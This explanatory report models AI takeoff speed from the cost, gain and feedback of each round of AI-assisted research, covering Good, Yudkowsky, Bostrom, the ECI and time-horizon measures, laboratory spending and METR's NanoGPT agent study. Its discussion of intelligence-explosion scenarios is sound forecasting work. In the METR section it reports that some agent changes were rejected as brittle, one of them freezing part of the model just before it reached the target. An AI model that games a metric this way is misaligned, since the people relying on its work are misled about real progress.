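# Modelling AI takeoff speed from the cost of each iteration, the gain it brings and the feedback to the next system

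## What takeoff speed is and what the models take apart

AI takeoff is the rise of artificial intelligence from one level of capability, usually that of a skilled human, to a much higher one. Takeoff speed is how fast that rise happens. If the first system to match human researchers arrived in January 2030 and one far more capable than them arrived in July 2031, the takeoff would have taken 18 months, and governments and companies would have had about that long to respond.

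Much of the current vocabulary for takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on speed, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He measures from human-level machine intelligence to a radically superintelligent machine. Other authors use different start and end points, so a "two-year takeoff" can refer to different events in different papers.

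Some forecasters plot a measure of AI capability over time, fit a curve and extend it. Others model the process behind the curve, asking how much money and time one round of improvement takes, how much capability it adds, and how much the improved system speeds up work on its successor.

That process is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people mean different things by the term. In a note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two researchers sorted its uses. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply it to any feedback from the capability of models to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, mean improvement that runs with full autonomy. The note accompanies a longer paper by the same two researchers and seven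 other economists, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They remark there that the loosest use could cover almost any technology in human history, and they don't use the term in their technical work.

This report uses the term loosely, to mean AI systems contributing to the development of better AI systems, whether or not progress accelerates as a result. A laboratory whose assistant writes 5 percent of the code for its successor meets this definition. It can do so for years without ever reaching self-sustaining acceleration, a much stronger condition in which the growth rate of AI capability rises with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

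### One round in a laboratory

A laboratory finishes an AI system and gives it to its own researchers, who use it to write code, plan experiments and analyse results. Running the system uses inference compute, the processing power a trained model needs in use, and trying out ideas uses experimental compute. The work produces better algorithms, meaning changes to a model's design or training that achieve the same capability with less computation. The laboratory combines these with data and a great deal of training compute in a large training run. It then tests the new system and gives it to the same researchers, who start again with a better tool. One pass through this loop is a round, and the calendar time it takes is the generation time.

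The cost of an iteration consists of salaries, chips for experiments and for the assistant, the training run, and the months it all takes. The gain is the difference in capability between the successor and the system before it. The feedback is the extra research that people and machines together get done once the laboratory starts using the new system.

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple version of this measure, based on the training compute needed to match the text-prediction score of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They estimate that this compute fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, but acknowledge that a fuller measure would include performance on actual tasks.

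Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory that triples its training compute and doubles its algorithmic efficiency has six times the effective compute.

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If one percent more experimental compute brings 0.4 percent more algorithmic improvement from the same staff, the elasticity is 0.4. Elasticities along a chain multiply, which makes them convenient for modelling loops. Suppose one percent more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.6 percent, and one percent more capability raises research effort by 0.5 percent. Then one percent more algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by 0.3 percent.

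Such a link can be weaker than it seems. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google's search engine. Suppose Google makes search 10 percent faster. Its employees spend perhaps 0.5 percent of their working hours searching the web, so the company saves 0.05 percent of its work time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is too weak for anyone to notice. If the product did nearly all of the employees' work, the same 10 percent improvement would make them nearly 10 percent more productive. Feedback strength, the percentage rise in research effort per one percent rise in capability, would go from about 0.005 to about 1 because the same improvement would affect a larger share of the work.

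### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes a loop in which a machine designs its successor. The statistician I. J. Good started from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought one could probably build the equivalent of a human baby for many times the expense, and a baby Newton for "a further small percentage increase in cost". People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected an explosive development in science to follow, far faster than any before it, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

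The better-known version came three years later, in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

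The premises establish only that the designer improves from round to round, and a better designer may face a harder problem. Suppose a first round takes 12 months and its product lets the laboratory do 20 percent more research per month. If the next improvement of the same size takes the same amount of work, the second round lasts 10 months. If it takes 50 percent more work because the easy ideas have gone, the second round lasts 15 months, so progress slows even though the designer is better. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection to Good's "unquestionably", and add that the loop can also stall on an input that better AI does not supply.

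Good had seen part of this problem. In his 1962 essay he considered a ceiling on machine intelligence and called it "odds on" that none exists, and the volume's editor added that some scientific problems might stay intractable even for a very capable machine. But steadily rising difficulty is enough to defeat the argument, even without a ceiling. The remark about baby Newton is in effect a guess that large gains near the human level take little effort, and the 1965 syllogism depends on some such guess.

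### Returns on reinvested cognition

Half a century later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast Good's conclusion as an open problem about returns on investment. He asked how much additional cognitive work an AI gets back when it puts cognitive work into faster hardware or better algorithms for itself.

He introduced the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces through the fissions it causes. A reaction dies out if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the chain reaction could not sustain itself without them. If prompt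 neutrons, which fission releases almost instantly, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

At that k a doubling takes some 1,150 generations either way. The gain per generation is identical and the speed differs by a factor of 1,200, all of it from generation time. Yudkowsky made the same point about money: where gains can go straight back into the investment, a return of 1.001-fold in an hour beats a return of 100-fold in a year. Compounded hourly, the small return comes to roughly 6,300-fold over the year. An estimate of how much each AI system improves on the last therefore gives no takeoff speed until someone adds how long a round takes. (A constant k above one, it is worth noting, gives a constant growth rate. Self-sustaining acceleration needs the growth rate itself to rise.)

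Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns grow so slowly, for instance with the logarithm of the work invested, that each reinvestment adds less than the last and the series levels off. With k slightly above one, AI joins the world economy as one more contributor and growth picks up gradually. With k well above one and short reinvestment times, the AI far outpaces everyone else. He leaned towards the third outcome, mainly because human evolution showed no sign of needing ten times as long for each successive advance in brains. He admitted that this evidence is hard to quantify, and it is weak support for a claim about software engineering.

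His other precedents show very different returns. Exponentially more computing power gave chess programs only linear gains in search depth, while Intel's exponentially growing research spending produced even faster exponential growth in processors. He concluded that there is no ready-made general law of returns, so one should model the causes, for example by treating chess strength as a function of computing power and programmers' hours. This conclusion about method holds up better than his forecast.

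### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom compressed the matter into one line: the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes it as

dI/dt = O / R

and complains that Bostrom supplies no units for any of the three. *What is optimization power, formally?*, a forum post, goes further: the book defines optimization power only by way of the rate of change and recalcitrance, which makes the equation nearly a tautology. Both complaints are fair, and both lapse once someone measures effort and gain separately.

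Suppose a round takes 1,000 researcher-months of work and raises a capability index (I) by 10 points. Recalcitrance (R) is then 100 researcher-months per point. A laboratory that supplies 100 researcher-months of effort each month finishes the round in 10 months and gains one point a month, which is its optimization power (O) divided by R. Recalcitrance thus combines the cost of a round with its gain, while feedback is the part of O that grows with I. If the new system raises the laboratory's effort to 120 and recalcitrance stays the same, progress speeds up to 1.2 points a month. If recalcitrance also rises to 150, progress slows to 0.8.

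The ratio does not account for time that more effort cannot shorten. A training run or a safety test may take weeks no matter how many researchers there are, so a model of rounds has to include that delay separately.

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely because he expected optimization power to climb steeply after the crossover, the point past which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6* sets out his argument in ten steps, showing that it also depends on recalcitrance staying low from the crossover to superintelligence. The summary's author does not find the argument convincing. Benthall showed that if optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, while recalcitrance that also rises in proportion to intelligence gives linear growth. A third possible case is that each advance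 makes the next one easier. The calculation below sets the first doubling at 12 months in all three cases.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence doubles | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| Stays constant | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Halves | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |

In the bottom row, infinitely many further doublings fit into 24 months. This is singular growth, which mathematically reaches infinity at a finite date and in reality has to break down at some point. The feedback is equally strong in all three rows, and an observer who had seen only the first 12 months could not tell which row described the world.

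Benthall thinks the world is near the top row or worse. He treats intelligence as prediction and considers a machine that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Once its calculations are exact, it cannot improve them further. It also cannot run faster than its hardware allows, has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions, and depends on its surroundings for data. The argument is sound for a sealed machine, but a laboratory buys chips and collects data. The limit set by perfect calculation also doesn't show how far today's systems are from reaching it. Benthall himself says the case is not decisive.

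### What extending a trend does instead

A single-trend extrapolation fits one curve to one capability measure over time and extends it, with no term for effort, difficulty or feedback. Yudkowsky recalls asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil about a chart that extended Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer equals a billion human brains. He asked whether minds that powerful would build chips faster. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going, and suggested that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the designers got better.

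Yudkowsky objected that chips improve because engineers work on them, so the trend should depend on the engineers. If computing speed doubles every 18 months and the researchers run on computers, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9, then 4.5, and the total converges on 36 months. He did not believe that figure, but offered it as an extrapolation exactly as naive as extending the 18-month trend. It holds the researchers' own time per doubling constant instead of calendar time. Economists call this point the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who showed that a regularity observed under one policy can fail when the policy changes.

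The economist Robin Hanson disagreed. He argued that people who reason from the inner details of a case forget how fast errors accumulate, and that it is far too easy to invent abstractions for a future nobody can check. Difficulty can't be measured the way transistors on a chip can be counted. But a forecaster who extends the trend line still assumes that rising effort, including whatever AI adds to it, will keep offsetting the rising difficulty of each advance, as it has so far. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that curves nobody can observe directly leave a lot of room for error.

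## Choosing the measure of capability

Modelling takeoff one iteration at a time requires a numerical measure of capability that links the research that went into a system to the research people then do with it. Forecasters mostly choose among two measures of what went into a system, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute, and two of how it performs on tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon.

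### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its training compute, to work out how much of an improvement came from compute, and they credit the rest to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain.

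The usual calculation assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that past progress has favoured large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues write down an extreme case of this, with C for capability and T for training compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A again, to 200, adds nothing until the laboratory has more compute. Automated researchers could then keep finding excellent algorithms that nobody has enough chips to exploit. The bias may not be inevitable, though, because laboratories whose compute kept growing had little reason to look for methods that work well without more of it.

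Effective compute expresses the size of a training run in terms of an older method, but does not measure what the run achieved. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would produce every ability. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works where a program can check the answers. On other tasks, performance may level off however large the run.

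### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and most benchmarks stop being useful within one to three years because the best models get nearly everything right. The research organisation Epoch AI built ECI to compare models over longer periods. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks, using models that took several of them to work out which are harder. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model to its expected score on a benchmark:

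expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(ECI − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose ECI equals D should score 50 percent. A statistical procedure estimates every model's ECI and every benchmark's D and α together from the scores alone, without release dates or compute figures, so any relation found between ECI and compute is not built into the estimates.

Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The effect of one point on test results depends on the benchmark. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 points to go from 20 to 80 percent. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points. One extra point raises the odds of success by roughly 23 percent on ARC-AGI and 8 percent on WeirdML.

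Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But this depends on the S-shaped curve used in the formula. A different S-shaped curve could keep the models in nearly the same order while widening some gaps and narrowing others.

ECI has no maximum, but Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. A model that scored above 90 percent on every benchmark would therefore get no ECI score until someone wrote harder tests. Developers can also inflate a model's score by training towards particular benchmarks, and old models' scores shift slightly whenever Epoch adds new data.

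### The time horizon

METR's time horizon measures capability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a skilled person needs for tasks on which a model is expected to succeed at a stated rate. To estimate it, METR times people on software and research tasks and has the model attempt each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts 50 percent success. If that horizon doubles, the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people twice as long.

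*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, defines a one-month task as 167 working hours. It also found that horizons can differ by a large factor depending on the kind of task and on whose times serve as the reference. If faster workers set those times, the same tasks count as shorter and every model's horizon shrinks.

The original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), with fewer tasks at the longer lengths. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, of which 31 should take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. On the new suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Changing the tasks also made the measured trend steeper,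 although the models were the same. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent.

### What a change of scale alters

The shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used. If a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. Ord gives the example of Elo, the chess rating system. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that the first beats the second. A program that gains 400 Elo points every decade improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in strength, which multiplies by ten each decade. Both descriptions of the program's progress are equally correct.

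ECI and the time horizon are related in much the same way, so the same progress can appear as a straight line on a chart of ECI and as an exponential on a chart of the time horizon. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five ECI points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to four doublings, or a horizon 16 times as long.

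Whether growth counts as faster than exponential also depends on the measure. If the logarithm of a quantity grows exponentially, the logarithm of that logarithm grows only linearly. Singular growth, where a quantity goes to infinity by a finite date, depends less on the choice of measure. Ord calls two measures "similar" if one growing without bound implies that the other does too. A and log A are similar in this sense, so if A goes to infinity on some date, log A does too.

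The measures stop agreeing when one of them has a maximum. Ord compares a system's mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure, with its percentage of correct answers. Suppose accuracy starts at 90 percent and rises by one percentage point a month, and the time between failures is counted in tasks.

| Month | Accuracy | Tasks per failure, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
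| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The right-hand column shows singular growth. The middle column shows a system that improves steadily and then makes no more mistakes, which is unusual but not paradoxical. Ord borrows the physicists' term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that comes from how something is measured. The 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates.

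He considers the time horizon "somewhat like" a mean time between failures. On that reading, an infinite horizon would mean that a system does the kinds of tasks in METR's suite with perfect reliability at any length. Such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, which the suite does not test, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute. The fitted curve can also give an infinite horizon without perfect reliability. A model that succeeded on 80 percent of tasks at every length would never drop to 50 percent, so its horizon would be infinite even though it failed one task in five. A forecast that the horizon will reach infinity in a given year is therefore about one type of task and does not imply a superintelligent machine.

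### More AI labour or smarter AI

Economists like algorithmic efficiency partly because it avoids having to put intelligence on a scale. In models such as the one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson and colleagues, 2026), AI can already do research as well as a person, and the amount of AI labour equals computing power multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it.

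Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 copies of an AI researcher, and a better algorithm lets each copy run on half the chips. The laboratory can now run 2,000 copies, but none of them is any smarter. Ord argues that if progress speeds up from there, the model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent and would presumably do some of both. But the bound covers only work that more copies can do, because if a problem is beyond all 1,000 researchers, another 1,000 of the same ability may not help much.

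A laboratory can also use its savings for a larger effective training run and get a more capable model. To include this option, a forecaster needs a separate measure of capability and an estimate of how capability changes with efficiency.

### Narrow and broad capability

Even a good measure of capability may combine abilities that have different effects. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so an AI that was very good at speeding up training code could accelerate its own development even if it was poor at running a warehouse.

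Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third. Each doubling adds six points to narrow capability, which therefore gains 6, 12 and 24 points in successive years. Broad capability gains six points per doubling in the first year, three in the second and one and a half in the third, so it gains six points every year. Progress therefore accelerates on the narrow measure, which the laboratory sees, but stays steady on the broad measure, which its customers see.

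The condition for broad acceleration has one more term than the condition for narrow acceleration. This term is the percentage change in the elasticity of broad capability with respect to A when A rises by one percent. If the elasticity falls as A rises, the term is negative, and broad acceleration requires a stronger research loop. A shortage of data about practical work could cause the elasticity to fall. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so the scenario is plausible.

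Cunningham and colleagues call their division a strong simplification. They expect a narrow acceleration to spread to other tasks with easily checked results, including much of mathematics and programming. An AI working on narrow problems might also discover methods that help everywhere. ECI blurs the distinction because it averages over many kinds of test. Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for single fields, such as software engineering, which may more closely track the ability that feeds back into research.

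### Capability as the exponential of ECI

The calculations in later sections follow Cunningham and colleagues in defining capability as C = e^ECI, so each ECI point multiplies C by about 2.7. ECI has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude, so the elasticity of C to training compute is nearly constant. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 6.5. If better algorithms and more compute contribute only through effective compute, the same figure applies to algorithmic efficiency, A, and doubling A adds about 4.5 ECI points. The evidence that better algorithms help large training runs more than small ones casts some doubt on that assumption.

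The figure of 6.5 is much larger than the elasticities in the earlier examples, which were below one, because of the exponential. Acceleration depends on the loop strength, which is the product of three quantities: the returns to research (how many doublings of A one doubling of research effort sustains), the feedback strength, and the elasticity of capability to A. Only the last two involve capability, and their product is the percentage rise in research effort per one percent rise in A, which does not depend on the scale of C.

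Suppose, for illustration, that a model has an ECI of 150 and that one more point raises research effort by 10 percent. The calculation below uses three definitions of capability.

| Definition of capability | Elasticity of capability to A | Feedback strength | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^ECI | 6.5 | 0.095 | 0.62 |
| A scale that doubles every five ECI points, like the time horizon at ECI's launch | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
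| ECI itself | 0.043 | 14.3 | 0.62 |

The cancellation works only if both elasticities use the same definition. Multiplying 6.5 from the top row by 0.69 from the middle row gives 4.5, which is about seven times too high and could lead someone to wrongly predict an explosion.

The definition still affects what counts as an acceleration in capability itself. If capability is defined as ECI, its elasticity with respect to A falls from 0.050 at a score of 130 to 0.043 at 150, so steady exponential growth in A would appear as slowing growth in capability. If capability is defined as e^ECI, the elasticity stays roughly constant, and capability accelerates exactly when algorithmic efficiency does, provided training compute stays fixed.

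## Pricing and timing one round of improvement

A laboratory that wants its next model to score a few ECI points higher pays for researchers, data, a final training run, compute for experiments, and compute to run the AI systems that help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues collected the public figures on each cost, most of which are outsiders' estimates based on press reports and company filings.

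| Input | Share of cost | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | About a third of the cost of training a model | Total staff grows 2 to 3 times a year |
| Compute for experiments | About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | The world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3 times a year |
| Compute to run AI researchers | Unknown | Its share of OpenAI's research compute rose 100-fold in six months |
| Final training run | About 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | Training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010 |
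| Data | Unknown | Unknown |

### Experiments and the final run

Counting only the final training run, the one that produces the version a company releases, is a common way to price a model, but it can understate the cost of a round of improvement. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about $500 million, a tenth of the total, went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The other $4.5 billion is loosely labelled "experimental compute", and it paid for synthetic data and basic research as well as trial runs at various scales.

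One year of data from OpenAI alone is thin evidence. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, added two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu converted the number of calculations needed to train each released model into chip-hours, allowing for the fraction of a chip's top speed that training achieves. They then estimated the cost of the final runs by assuming a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Final runs came to 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI.

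The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model's family, the share falls to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already works, but three companies are too few to tell whether this is true. These figures are also shares of spending, and experiments account for a smaller share of the computation because chips sit idle more during experiments than during a final run.

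### Staff, chips and the missing figures

The growth rates for staff and chips are both proxies. Staff totals, for example, include salespeople and lawyers. If a company grows from 1,000 employees to 2,500 while its research team grows from 400 to 600, its staff has grown by a factor of 2.5 but its research team by a factor of only 1.5. A forecaster who used total staff growth to estimate growth in researchers would overstate how fast research effort is growing.

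The chip figure covers the whole world, and a single laboratory can grow faster. Epoch AI put OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, up from a year before. Anthropic's research spending has also grown faster than the chip stock, at least in dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up almost fivefold from $1.20 billion a year earlier.

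Anthropic does not disclose how this sum divides between experiments, final runs and running Claude for its own staff. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what laboratories spend to run AI researchers, and very little on what they pay for data. They also found no research budgets covering several years and no staff counts that separate researchers from everyone else. Even the training compute is uncertain for models released since 2024.

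OpenAI gave one clue about AI researchers in July 2026, when it reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 percent, but it could be almost anything today. Spending may also understate how much work the AI does, since Redwood Research estimates that current frontier models complete tasks at their 50 percent time horizon for roughly 3 percent of what a person would cost.

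### From input growth to research effort

The models need a single growth rate for research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues take the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending:

g(R) = S(L) × g(L) + S(E) × g(E) + S(K) × g(K)

Here L is human researchers, E is experimental compute and K is the compute that runs AI researchers. S is an input's share of research spending, and g is its growth rate expressed as a natural logarithm, so an input that triples in a year has a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. The final training run counts towards the price of the round but not towards R, because it turns research into a finished model and adds no research itself.

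The weights should be the elasticities of research effort to each input. Nobody has measured these well, but spending shares can replace them if laboratories minimise costs. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on research, with $70 million going to chips for experiments and $30 million to researchers' salaries. If the last dollar spent on chips brought more research than the last dollar spent on salaries, the laboratory could get more research for the same money by moving dollars from salaries to chips. It would keep moving them until the last dollar spent on either brought the same amount. At that point, one percent more researchers costs $0.3 million and brings as much extra research as adding 0.3 percent to the whole budget. The elasticity for researchers is therefore 0.3, the same as their share of spending.

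The last step assumes that doubling every input doubles R. This assumption is harmless, because R is only an index, and any loss from having more people work at once shows up later, in the returns to research. The assumption that laboratories minimise costs is more doubtful. Anthropic says it cannot get enough compute to meet demand. A chip it keeps for research may therefore cost it more in lost sales than in rent, in which case the spending share understates how much chips matter. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even when a firm misjudges, its spending reveals what it believes each input is worth.

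Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic, Z.ai and MiniMax. The Anthropic breakdown does not separate staff from other costs, and it relies on press reports that put total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives the company's own figure for operating expenses as $12.65 billion. The Z.ai and MiniMax breakdowns come from audited-style listing documents and are more useful here. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025. Subtracting 12.3 percent of the compute spending for final runs leaves about $160 million for experiments, so the split between experiment compute and staff is 69 to 31. For MiniMax it is 70 to 30.

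With 70 percent on experiments growing 3.3-fold a year, and 30 percent on staff growing 2.5-fold:

g(R) = 0.7 × ln 3.3 + 0.3 × ln 2.5 = 0.84 + 0.27 = 1.11

Research effort therefore triples each year, since e^1.11 is about 3.0. Cunningham and colleagues also use a tripling, but they assume that staff and chips both grow threefold, so the weights make no difference.

The weights matter little here either, because the number of researchers and the amount of experimental compute grow at similar rates. The result is 2.9 with an even split and 3.2 with a 90 to 10 split. Changing the growth rates has more effect. If the number of researchers grows only 1.5-fold, the result drops to 2.6. If experimental compute grows fivefold, as Anthropic's research compute bill nearly did, the result rises to about 4.

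AI researchers are harder to include because their share of spending is changing so quickly. Suppose it climbs at a steady percentage rate from 0.05 percent to 5 percent within a year, while total spending triples and prices stay the same. The compute that runs AI researchers then grows 300-fold. Weighting this growth by their average share over the year, about 1 percent, makes research effort grow 3.2-fold. Using the closing share of 5 percent gives 3.8-fold, which is too high for that year because the share was far lower for most of it. The higher figure does give some idea of what would follow if such growth continued from the new base.

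A second way to get the same number is to subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. If spending quadruples and prices rise by a third, research effort has tripled. In practice, the price index is hard to construct because compute gets cheaper every year while wages do not, and no standard index covers this mix.

### What $10,000 of agent research bought

Company accounts show how much research cost but not what each dollar achieved. METR (2026) measured both for one small problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed standard of text prediction as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

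METR wanted to find each AI agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

To price human work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who had spent about 140 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8 percent speedup, or about 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion. Its estimates were well below the contributors' own, so METR scaled them up by 58 percent. The adjusted estimates came to around 16 hours per 1 percent speedup, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The price of a 1 percent speedup stayed about the same as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, but METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

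The estimated cost of the human work is probably too low because it leaves out background thinking and the research behind ideas that contributors took from published papers. METR estimates that borrowed ideas took about two hours of work per 1 percent of speedup, and original ideas about eight times as long.

METR tested six models as agents, starting them from a March 2026 record with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on chips and its own running costs. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. Because training times vary by chance, METR then re-ran each claimed improvement more than 40 times.

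Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found nothing that passed this check. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 percent. At METR's rate for human work, $10,000 would have bought a speedup of about 4 percent.

The horizon depends strongly on the price of human work, as METR's own check makes clear:

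| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

An agent can beat people at $1,000 and still fail to beat them at $10,000, even though the larger budget covers ten runs. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and once it has found them, further runs add little. The gains also varied in quality. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, but called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs". He rejected others as brittle, such as one that froze part of the model just before it reached the target.

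The study may understate what agents can contribute, for several reasons. METR considers its set-up wasteful, since constant access to so many chips encouraged needless experiments, though it doubts that a less wasteful one would have raised the maximum speedup. The starting record already included some improvements made by AI, which left fewer easy ones. METR tested agents working alone, so the result does not cover people working with an agent's help. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that the newest generation of models could change the result. The choice of NanoGPT, however, favours the agents, because it is an unusually convenient problem, with a single score and a test that takes less than two minutes. An improvement to a frontier model may cost millions of dollars to verify.

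The breakdown of costs is as useful as the horizon for modelling rounds of improvement. The two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips across all their records, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". The agents, by contrast, spent most of their money on chips. Cost shares taken from human-led research may therefore understate the weight a model should give to experiments once agents do more of the work, even allowing for the waste in METR's set-up.

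### How long a round takes

Spending on an improvement brings no gain until the feedback loop is complete. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a range from seconds to decades for how long this takes. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that supplies it with tools and instructions, in seconds. A better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, takes months to produce gains. New chip designs for existing factories take a few years, and replacing the lithography process that prints today's most advanced chips would take decades. Even buying more of the current chips is slow, and Anthropic says that it purchases capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

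An agent can quickly and repeatedly rewrite its scaffold, but Ord expects it to run out of improvements soon if the model inside never changes. Most forecasts of a rapid takeoff in software therefore depend on a slower loop that includes training a new model and takes months.

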